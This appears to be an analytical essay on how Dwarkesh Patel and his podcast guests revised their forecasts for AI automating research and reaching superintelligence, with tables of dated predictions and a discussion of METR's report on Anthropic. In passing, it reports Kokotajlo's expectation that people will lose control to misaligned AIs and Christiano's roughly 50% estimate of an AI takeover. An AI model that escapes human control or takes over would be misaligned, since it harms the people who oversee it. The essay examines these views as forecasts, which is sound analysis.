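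Earlier in 2026, in the episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel asked Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to automate many jobs. Three years earlier, he had asked Sanderson whether an Olympiad gold medal would amount to AGI, and Sanderson had said it would be just another benchmark. Patel now thought this answer had been wise. The November essay's argument doesn't depend on success in mathematics implying general ability, because an AI that can do machine-learning research could be hopeless at editing video and still help build a successor that can do both.

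He now accepts the route that he had called "super implausible" in December 2025. He had objected because he thought models couldn't learn from experience, and that automated researchers without that ability were very unlikely to discover how to create it. He still holds the first belief. He gave up the second because he had seen how much AI could discover in mathematics without learning from experience, and because he now thinks AI research also has results that can be checked. An automated researcher doesn't need six months of experience in a job if it can test thousands of ideas and measure which ones work.

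Patel now agrees with what Kokotajlo and Greenblatt told him in June 2025, that AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn like a person. In December he had mocked the idea that having a large number of AI researchers would make up for what they lacked. Their number is now a large part of his own argument, since he expects tireless AI researchers to find improvements that people never had time to look for.

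The December objection still has some force where research depends on judgement that people build up over years, a point Schulman had made in September. AI could run nearly all the tests while people still chose which questions were worth testing. For progress to go six times as fast, choosing questions and waiting for experiments could together take at most a sixth of the time that research used to take.

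## How guests changed their own forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel in June 2025 that AI might take over AI research before it could learn on the job. By the time Patel accepted this, Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast dates later and then earlier again. Two other guests, Ege Erdil and Paul Christiano, also sounded more bullish in November 2026 than in their previous interviews with Patel. Dario Amodei said AI had progressed about as he expected.

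The table compares dated forecasts by the same person. Where the milestone differs, the gap between the dates doesn't measure a change of mind.

| Guest | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Milestone | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027, while writing *AI 2027* | 2028 (June 2025) | Same: median for an intelligence explosion | None |
| Kokotajlo | 2028 (June 2025) | "Around 2030" (January 2026) | Unclear: he named no milestone for the second date | Progress slower than in the scenario |
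| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Same: median for AI that replaces a company's software engineers | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 (November 2026) | Nearly the same: AI takes over AI research | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |
| Erdil | Around 2045 (April 2025) | 2040 (November 2026) | Possibly different: all remote work, then "full automation" | None in the episode notes |
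| Erdil | Not plausible (April 2025, in Patel's summary) | 10–20% within three years (November 2026) | Roughly the same: an intelligence explosion | None in the episode notes |
| Amodei | About 2026 (2023) | 90% within ten years (February 2026) | Different: an hour's human-like conversation, then a "country of geniuses" | He reported no real change |
| Christiano | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 (2023) | One in three within a year (November 2026) | Different: AI able to build a Dyson sphere, then superintelligence | AI is automating AI development |

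This section omits Tamay Besiroglu, Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever because it has only one forecast from each, which can't show a change. In April 2025, Besiroglu told Patel to take five years, or 20%, off Erdil's date, which puts his own forecast at 2040 or 2041.

### Kokotajlo's way back to 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of them, Scott Alexander, summarised it in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* as predicting that AI would pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

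Part of the complication is how Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote the scenario. He told Lawfare that at each moment they had chosen what they thought was the most likely continuation. A story built this way can easily end too early. Suppose a forecast has four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. Choosing the likelier outcome every time gives a total of two years, but the chance that all four steps are quick is only 13%, and the median total is four years.

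Many people nevertheless read the title "AI 2027" as the authors' forecast. Kokotajlo later said the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

The scenario attracted attention partly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post by Kokotajlo that Alexander thought had turned out remarkably well. Alexander had volunteered on *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge, but he did list some errors. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda that never came.

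In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates. Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave "around 2030" as his own prediction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also reported a date of 2034 for superintelligence, but that came from the model, and his own forecasts were earlier. His median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. He and his colleagues define this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

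Three months later, he moved that median to the middle of 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons, most of them based on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. METR had released a new version of its test, and new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

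He also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. Cutting the task length to a third removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, his impression of one model, rather than the measured trend, accounts for a little over six months of a shift of roughly a year and a half.

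Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned two weaker pieces of evidence. Events had been moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028 if that pace continued. Some researchers at AI companies also said, publicly and privately, that they still expected automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave these views only a little weight because many other researchers had longer timelines.

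### The November update

By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, because a company must prefer its AIs working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, he and the rest of the group said the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

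Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason they changed their forecast. They estimated that if Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before and AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone had multiplied its speed by 1.7 (about 2 to the power of 0.8). That speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group had said for a year was too fast.

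They then tried several ways of getting a date from this:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's forecasting model in which AI had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7 by November 2026 gave a median of February 2027.

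The earliest date is the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model's probability of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. Such an unlikely result could mean that the world followed one of the model's rare fast paths, or that the model is wrong and those paths are a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

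The other dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate. If the total speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2. The group posted the analysis quickly because they thought it was urgent. They warned that it might contain errors but doubted that any would undermine the main conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in a reasonable direction but that some people were going too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

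The technologist Ramez Naam, who had already disputed Patel's argument, thought forecasts like these relied on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the tasks AI could handle in real research were much shorter than the forecasts implied. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations from METR's chart.

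Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not released comparable figures, while METR's estimate of acceleration covered only Anthropic. They could both be right. But the two companies' models are similar in ability, so it would be odd if AI were transforming research at one while improving so slowly on long tasks at the other. A more likely explanation is that benchmark scores rise faster than the ability to do messy work, a possibility METR itself had raised.

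### Erdil's move from 2045 to 2040

Erdil's forecast moved about five years earlier. In their April 2025 interview, Erdil told Patel "around 2045" for an AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does. In November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The change can look like fifteen years because Patel titled the opening of the 2025 interview "AGI will take another 3 decades" and asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years, although Erdil had just given a date 20 years away.

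Erdil's forecast could still have moved by more than five years. Patel's notes for the November episode mention only "full automation", and if Erdil meant physical work as well, he had moved to an earlier date for a harder milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060. That is a different milestone, so comparing it with 2040 would exaggerate how much he changed his mind.

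Besiroglu had explained the long timelines in April 2025. Over about ten years, AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years: playing complex games, then language, then reasoning. During that time, developers had increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude. He thought they could add only three or four more before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. Models still lacked abilities such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently and combining different kinds of input. At one every three years, AI would gain six or seven more abilities in the 20 years to 2045.

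Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil what would prove them wrong. Besiroglu said he would substantially revise his view if an AI could download an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam and play it to the end. Erdil had said earlier that AI still seemed very far from this. Besiroglu would also change his mind if OpenAI earned something like $500 billion, but not if it earned $100 billion, which he already thought fairly likely.

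OpenAI's reported revenue in September 2026 was below even the smaller figure. But Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027. He also expects AI to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

If Erdil accepts Besiroglu's test, this position is strange, because a forecaster who is fairly sure he will soon see evidence for earlier dates should move most of the way to those dates now. Erdil may already have done so, and 2040 may be the result. He may also have decided that games are a narrower skill than they seemed, as he once said of chess and Go.

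Erdil's view of an intelligence explosion seems to have changed more than his median. In the notes to the April 2025 interview, Patel wrote that Erdil and Besiroglu didn't think one was plausible. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since changes in farming, transport, law and finance had mattered as well as engines. By November 2026 Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%. Few people would call a one-in-five chance implausible, but the size of the change is uncertain because Patel's earlier description contains no number.

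### What Erdil and Kokotajlo still dispute

Patel expected a debate when he brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for the episode of 27 November, but they agreed more than he expected. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled a November 2023 dialogue about timelines with Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's timelines were about three times as long as Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's were about three times as long as Cotra's, or about nine times as long as Kokotajlo's.

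Erdil's and Kokotajlo's median forecasts are no closer now. Erdil's 2040 is more than thirteen years away, and Kokotajlo's date for automated research is about a year away, although these are different milestones. But the gap looked much smaller when Patel asked about the next few years. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion at over 50%, and Erdil put it at 10–20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that even a 10–20% chance meant the world needed a sensible plan.

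Erdil said the main difference between them was how much each believed in a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, an AI company has a fixed amount of computing power and, apart from what AI generates, a roughly fixed amount of data. It builds better AIs, which use the same resources more efficiently to improve AI again. Progress explodes if this loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Erdil's example was ten years of progress in six months.

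That would be progress at 20 times the normal speed. Anthropic is working at about twice its earlier speed, so it would have to accelerate another tenfold to match that. Patel now expects AI research to go six times as fast, which would still be far short of the event Erdil described.

Kokotajlo and Erdil could disagree about whether AI will automate research, or about whether automated research will then set off the explosion. Even if both gave an 80% chance that AI fully automates research within three years, Kokotajlo's answer would require more than a 60% chance that an explosion follows in time, while Erdil's would imply only 13–25%. These figures are illustrative, and neither man gave them.

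The reasoning behind Erdil's earlier forecasts helps explain his doubt. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips will soon run short of useful experiments if major new abilities come mainly from more compute, but they can keep going for much longer if those abilities come mainly from better ideas. Erdil said the existing evidence wasn't enough to make him confident in the loop.

METR's report partly supports Kokotajlo, since it didn't attribute the acceleration to compute. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the report can't show how much AI would progress with a fixed amount.

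Kokotajlo thought AI would most likely take over the whole research process in 2027, but possibly in 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot after that, though he was less certain of this. He expected the weaknesses of current models, including how much data they need, to "melt away" fairly quickly, leaving AIs that could learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. He had made the same argument, with later dates, in a June 2025 reply to Patel's essay.

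In the episode notes, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". That is a little stronger than what Kokotajlo said in the opening exchange, where he gave better-than-even odds to automated research in 2027. Patel's wording would be accurate if Kokotajlo, usually the most bullish of the AI Futures group, was near the top of the group's 35–65% range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

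Patel had also introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

The two guests agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it would need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed about a pause, which the AI Futures group had called for that month and Erdil thought was premature. They also disagreed about how AIs far more numerous and capable than people would treat them, and whether it is reassuring that today's AIs mostly seem pretty nice. These disagreements don't depend much on dates, since someone can accept a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and still think a pause in 2026 would come too early to do much good.

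### Amodei and Christiano

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei what had changed most since their interview three years before. Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted the direction coding took. He was most surprised that so few people recognised how close the end was.

Amodei's two forecasts can't be compared directly because the second concerns a far more demanding milestone. In 2023 he expected that, in about three years, people would find it hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation. Patel thought this had come roughly true, but found it unsatisfying because such an AI still couldn't automate large parts of office work. Zvi thought it was still very easy to tell the two apart, though he accepted that a model could hold at least as good a conversation on most topics.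 In 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and personally expected it much sooner.

Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic, but acknowledged that it hadn't happened everywhere. Mowshowitz called the prediction clearly wrong and thought Amodei had overestimated how fast other companies would adopt the tools. Amodei's claim that progress has gone roughly as he expected is therefore about what the best models can do, and his forecasts of their use have been less reliable.

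Christiano's change looks much larger. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down.

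Christiano now gives a single year about twice the probability he once gave the period up to 2030. The milestones differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. He described the 2026 milestone as AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Such an AI should be able to work out most of the engineering for a Dyson sphere, even if building one took far longer.

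His reason was that AI was taking over more of its own development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of the research. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the same argument at greater length, drawing on lectures he had given that month. He expected much faster gains within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research the way it had already automated mathematics. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%.

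Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016, except for the timing. That suggests Christiano had changed his mind much more about when AI would automate research than about what would follow.

### Whether any guest credits Patel

Kokotajlo and his colleagues cited METR's measurements, new models and Anthropic's figures as reasons for changing their forecasts. Christiano cited the automation of AI research. Erdil's reasons are unknown. None of these guests cited Patel, his essays or something another guest said on his show.

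Patel may have influenced Kokotajlo without being credited. Kokotajlo agreed with most of Patel's June 2025 essay on continual learning, and six months later he had pushed his forecast back by about two years. But he had already moved his forecast to 2028 when he replied to the essay, and he attributed the later change to progress falling behind the scenario.

METR's influence is much easier to trace. Kokotajlo's group updated its forecast five days after METR's report came out, and Mowshowitz described Christiano's lectures as another prominent reaction to it. The agreement between Kokotajlo and Christiano in November is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, because if METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, both may have moved too far.

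## Whether guests or experience moved Patel

In June 2025 Patel attributed his shift to longer timelines to his own trials with language models. In November 2026 he attributed the reversal to debates with other people and AI's progress at tasks with checkable answers. To show how large a change these causes have to explain, the table lists his dated forecasts, starting with the essay he published on 26 December 2023.

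| Date | Milestone | Patel's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI, able to automate most cognitive labour | 70% by 2040 |
| March 2025 | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| December 2025 | AI learns on the job as well as a person | Another 5 to 10 years |
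| December 2025 | AI fully automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs | The next decade or two |
| Early 2026, as he recalled it in November | Superintelligence | At least the better part of a decade away |
| About mid-2026 | Models absorb what their copies learn at work | End of 2027, as a scenario |
| October 2026 | AI matches people in all cognitive domains | A couple of years away |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
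| November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

Only four of these forecasts include a probability, and Patel made all four by June 2025. He also rarely gave a date for the same milestone twice. The probability he gave for AGI by 2040 fell by ten percentage points between 2023 and 2025, and his date for AI that learns on the job hardly changed between June and December 2025. Only his date for superintelligence changed substantially, moving several years earlier during 2026.

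Patel gave his earlier date for superintelligence from memory, as what he would "probably" have said. A writer explaining a change of mind has some reason to remember his old view as further from his new one than it was. But in December 2025 he expected AI companies to still be short of AGI in 2030, so he can't have expected superintelligence by that year.

### How much the June 2025 essay changed

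Patel had already lowered his probability of AGI by 2040 to 60% before he published the June essay. The essay gives no figure for 2040, but his even bet that AI would learn on the job by 2032 allows a rough estimate. Patel never did this calculation, and it treats on-the-job learning as if it were AGI.

Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. For the total to reach 50% after seven years:

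(1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 9.4%

Patel expected the yearly chance to fall steeply once developers could no longer keep multiplying their compute. If it falls to 2% or 3% after 2032, eight more years bring the total by 2040 to:

1 − 0.5 × 0.98⁸ ≈ 57%

1 − 0.5 × 0.97⁸ ≈ 61%

The 60% from his book lies inside this range, so the essay looks like a fuller statement of the view he already held in March. The total would return to 70% only if the yearly chance after 2032 were about 6%. That would be a fall of a third, much smaller than the collapse he described.

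This calculation puts the fall later than Patel did. He told Bankless that the rapid growth in compute would end by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. Moving the fall to 2030 doesn't change the total for 2040, because the curve still has to reach 50% in 2032, but it puts about 47% of the probability before the middle of 2030. On that reading, Patel was giving nearly even odds to something like AGI by 2030, although people remember the essay for its pessimism.

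Part of the earlier fall from 70% to 60% could also have happened without Patel changing his mind. If he had spread his 70% evenly over the years, at about 7% a year, fifteen months without AGI would have lowered it to 67% by March 2025, because less time remained for AGI to arrive.

Treating on-the-job learning as equivalent to AGI could make the estimate too high or too low. An AI might learn like a person and still lack some other ability. If that gap had a one-in-five chance of lasting past 2040, the total chance of AGI by 2040 would drop to 46–49%, and Patel would have become clearly more pessimistic between March and June. Alternatively, AI might do nearly all cognitive work without learning on the job, as Amodei later argued. If that happened in a fifth of the cases where such learning hadn't arrived by 2040, the total would be 66–69%, almost the same as in 2023.

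Patel wrote in June that human-like learning would bring at least a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", so he seems to have regarded the two milestones as close together. By December he expected that something else would still be missing even after good progress on learning. The lower totals therefore fit his view at the end of 2025 better than his view in June.

### Trials and guests in 2025

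Patel's guests disagreed so widely that their views can't easily explain why he became more cautious. He began the June essay by noting that some of them put AGI 20 years away and others two. The guests he had interviewed most recently, Douglas and Bricken, expected fast progress, and he wrote much of the essay to disagree with them. Only weeks before the essay, he had argued against Erdil and Besiroglu, who expected slow progress.

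Patel did borrow one argument from guests. He argued against fast progress in computer use partly because training data was scarce, and he quoted Erdil and Besiroglu's company, Mechanize, on that point.

Patel described a version of the learning problem about eighteen months before he wrote about his podcast tools. In the appendix to his 2023 essay, he first gave the hopeful view that larger models would develop better ways of learning by themselves. This view relied on *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The essay's Skeptic replied that grokking was orders of magnitude less efficient than the way people absorb a new idea.

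He thanked both Besiroglu and Douglas for comments and discussion on that essay. They were already talking to him about these questions in 2023, before they argued opposite sides on his show, so it is hard to separate his guests' ideas from his own.

Still, the Skeptic worried about how many examples a model needs during training, whereas Patel complained in June 2025 that a customer can't teach a model anything lasting after its release. Someone who kept having to rewrite the same kind of paragraph would notice this. He had raised the problem with Douglas and Bricken in May, and he was paying a person to do the work. An earlier guest may have said something similar, but the best-known critics appeared on his podcast too late to have given him the idea. The Dwarkesh Podcast released Sutton's episode in September, Karpathy's in October and Sutskever's in November, and by then Patel was making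 the argument to them.

The trials probably turned a general doubt about language models into a specific one. They may also have moved his predicted date for AGI, though it is unclear by how much. He could not have done a hundred hours of testing in just the days before the essay, so some of the trials may have come before March and contributed to the 60% in his book. When Bankless asked him to explain that figure, he talked about missing abilities and about things taking longer than expected.

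### Mathematics and debate in 2026

Patel's experience of production work can't explain why he later shortened his timelines. He used AI for more chores in 2026. In a sponsor's message with the Grant Sanderson episode, he said that the code editor Cursor cut the advertisements out of his episodes so that he could post them on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and searched a collection of books and papers when he was preparing for interviews. But in November he still said that AI couldn't be his video editor, as he had observed in 2025, though he no longer treated this as a reason for longer timelines.

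There is better evidence for Patel's claim that mathematics changed his mind. He had been asking the relevant question in public for years, so he couldn't have invented it afterwards to justify a new forecast. He recalled asking Amodei in an earlier interview why language models, which know so much about many fields, didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. His April 2025 interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander had a ten-minute chapter on why the models weren't making discoveries. In November 2026 he wrote that AI was now doing this in mathematics and had produced hundreds of important results.

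Progress in mathematics wasn't enough by itself to change Patel's view. In the Sanderson interview, he already thought it would show what was coming in other fields, but he also asked how long AI's abilities could stay so narrow. He needed a reason to think that success in mathematics would carry over to AI research, and that automated research could get around AI's inability to learn on the job.

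People had been making that second argument to him for some fourteen months before he accepted it. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt made it in June 2025, and he rejected a version of it that December. In February 2026 Amodei told him that on-the-job learning might not be necessary, and Zvi remarked afterwards that Patel was still "remarkably obsessed with continual learning". The simplest explanation is that he took the argument seriously because of the results in mathematics.

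The debates he mentions probably mattered too, but the podcast episodes don't show a guest persuading him. In his September discussion with Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill, he was often the one arguing for fast progress. He may have been testing a view he had already formed, perhaps in debates with Greenblatt or in private.

### Which came first, the METR report or the new forecast?

The order of events in 2026 limits what METR and Christiano can have contributed:

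| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-August | Start of the three months in which Patel says he changed his mind |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes result |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 15 October | HotAir reports Patel's conversation with Cowen |
| 5 November | METR publishes its report on Anthropic |
| 13 November | Patel publishes his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 |
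| 16 November | Patel releases his interview with Christiano |

Patel had the main argument of the November essay before METR published its result. HotAir quotes him telling Cowen that digital minds would have filled their "cognitive gaps" by the end of the decade, "partly because we'll have automated A.I. research by then". METR's result may have made him more confident or brought his dates forward, but he had already accepted that AI research would be automated first.

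He could also have seen public evidence of an acceleration before October. The estimate of at least 1.5 times appeared in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate was Anthropic's own, which may be why Patel gave METR's outside assessment first in his essay.

Patel may have heard about METR's evidence before METR published anything, so publication dates can't rule out private influence. METR's staff were still working at Anthropic in October, when an Anthropic employee told Patel he had inside information about automated research. Patel says some of his debates took place off the podcast, so nobody else can check what he learned from them.

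Christiano's interview is harder to date. One chapter is about METR's finding that progress had doubled, so he and Patel almost certainly recorded the interview between 5 and 16 November, which could have been before or after Patel finished his essay. If it was before, Christiano may have influenced the final wording, but the interview came too late to influence what Patel told Cowen in October.

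Patel didn't drop his old objections in that interview. According to his published chapter list, about 23 of the 99 minutes covered learning from real-world experience and the gap between simulation and reality. In another chapter, he asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

Patel could also have read METR's report differently. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill, while others, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, were sceptical. Some sceptics complained that the published version lacked rigour, largely because of Anthropic's redactions, and others that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The second complaint contradicts METR's finding that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.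 Patel accepted METR's finding, as someone who already expected automated research probably would.

### Milestones and the choice of guests

Patel's timelines may only have seemed to lengthen in 2025, because he was using stricter definitions of AGI than the "most cognitive labor" of 2023. A change of milestone can't explain the reversal in 2026, when he gave superintelligence an earlier date even though it is harder to reach than any milestone he had dated before. But comparing his 2025 dates for AGI with his new forecast for automated AI research could exaggerate the change, because automated AI research is a narrower milestone that he expects sooner.

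Patel's guests might also have moved him toward longer timelines and then back toward shorter ones. In the autumn of 2025 he interviewed three people who doubted that current methods would be enough for AGI, and in November 2026 he interviewed Christiano and Kokotajlo, who expected superintelligence very soon. But he published his June 2025 essay before the first interviews and his November 2026 essay before the second, so the guests may reflect his interests at least as much as they shaped his views. He also kept inviting people who disagreed with him, including Erdil in November 2026.

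The people who helped Patel with the November essay are more likely to have influenced it. Thomas Larsen, of *AI 2027*, worked on it with him, and its example of the transformer came from conversations with Douglas. Both men knew the case for fast progress well, and they may have strengthened his version of it. Their help weakens any claim that he reached his conclusion independently, though it doesn't make the case wrong.

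### Did Patel follow general opinion?

Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how short timelines spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and how opinion reversed in the second half of 2025. At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected strong AGI in July 2031. By late January 2026, when Wiblin recorded the episode, they expected it in November 2033.

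Patel's 2032 date for on-the-job learning falls between those two dates, so by that measure his view in June 2025 was ordinary. In December he expected AGI in a decade or two. Taken literally, that means no earlier than about the end of 2035, which was later than the Metaculus forecast. But Patel's milestone was AI automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, while the Metaculus question is about when someone will announce the first general AI system.

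Patel doesn't seem to have lengthened his timelines because others did. He had published his 60% by 25 March 2025, when short timelines were still fashionable and *AI 2027* hadn't come out, and he published the June essay before wider opinion shifted. He may even have contributed to that shift. Wiblin lists Patel's June and December essays among his references and quotes him on the gap between how impressive models are and how useful they are. Patel's agreement with the wider field is therefore weak evidence that the field influenced him.

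The reasons overlapped more by December. Wiblin attributes the change of mood mainly to three technical disappointments:

- Models that had learned to reason about maths and code didn't become good at messier tasks such as booking a flight. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timelines.
- More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, which companies couldn't afford to keep increasing at the same rate.
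- Reinforcement learning needed enormous amounts of compute for modest gains, according to Toby Ord.

Patel used Ord's estimate in his December essay, and he too doubted that training on checkable tasks would produce general ability. His June essay relied much more on his own trials. Wiblin wasn't very confident in the technical explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale when gains from an old method began to shrink.

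METR's report moved many forecasters at once in November 2026, but Patel had told Cowen much the same thing in October. He may still have been influenced by an earlier change of mood among the people around him. On 12 September Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and Patel talks to people at the AI companies all the time. If they were all alarmed by the same unpublished results, talking to ten of them might have given him no more evidence than talking to one.

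### What Patel's own account can establish

Patel is the best source on what he believes and which arguments he had in mind when he wrote, but he can't know nearly as well what he would have believed without them. If he had never built a transcript tool, he might still have written a sceptical essay in June 2025, because he had worried since 2023 about how models learn. If OpenAI hadn't solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the spread of AI agents inside the AI companies might have persuaded him a few months later.

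Patel did not publish regular estimates of the probability of a single milestone, which would have been needed to separate the causes. If he had put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 30% in August, 50% the week after the Navier–Stokes announcement and 55% after METR's report, the announcement would explain most of the increase. If his estimate had already been 50% before the announcement, his debates would be a better explanation.

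A single forecast in an essay may also differ from Patel's usual view. He changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times before the *AI 2027* interview, so an essay published a week earlier or later might have given a different date.
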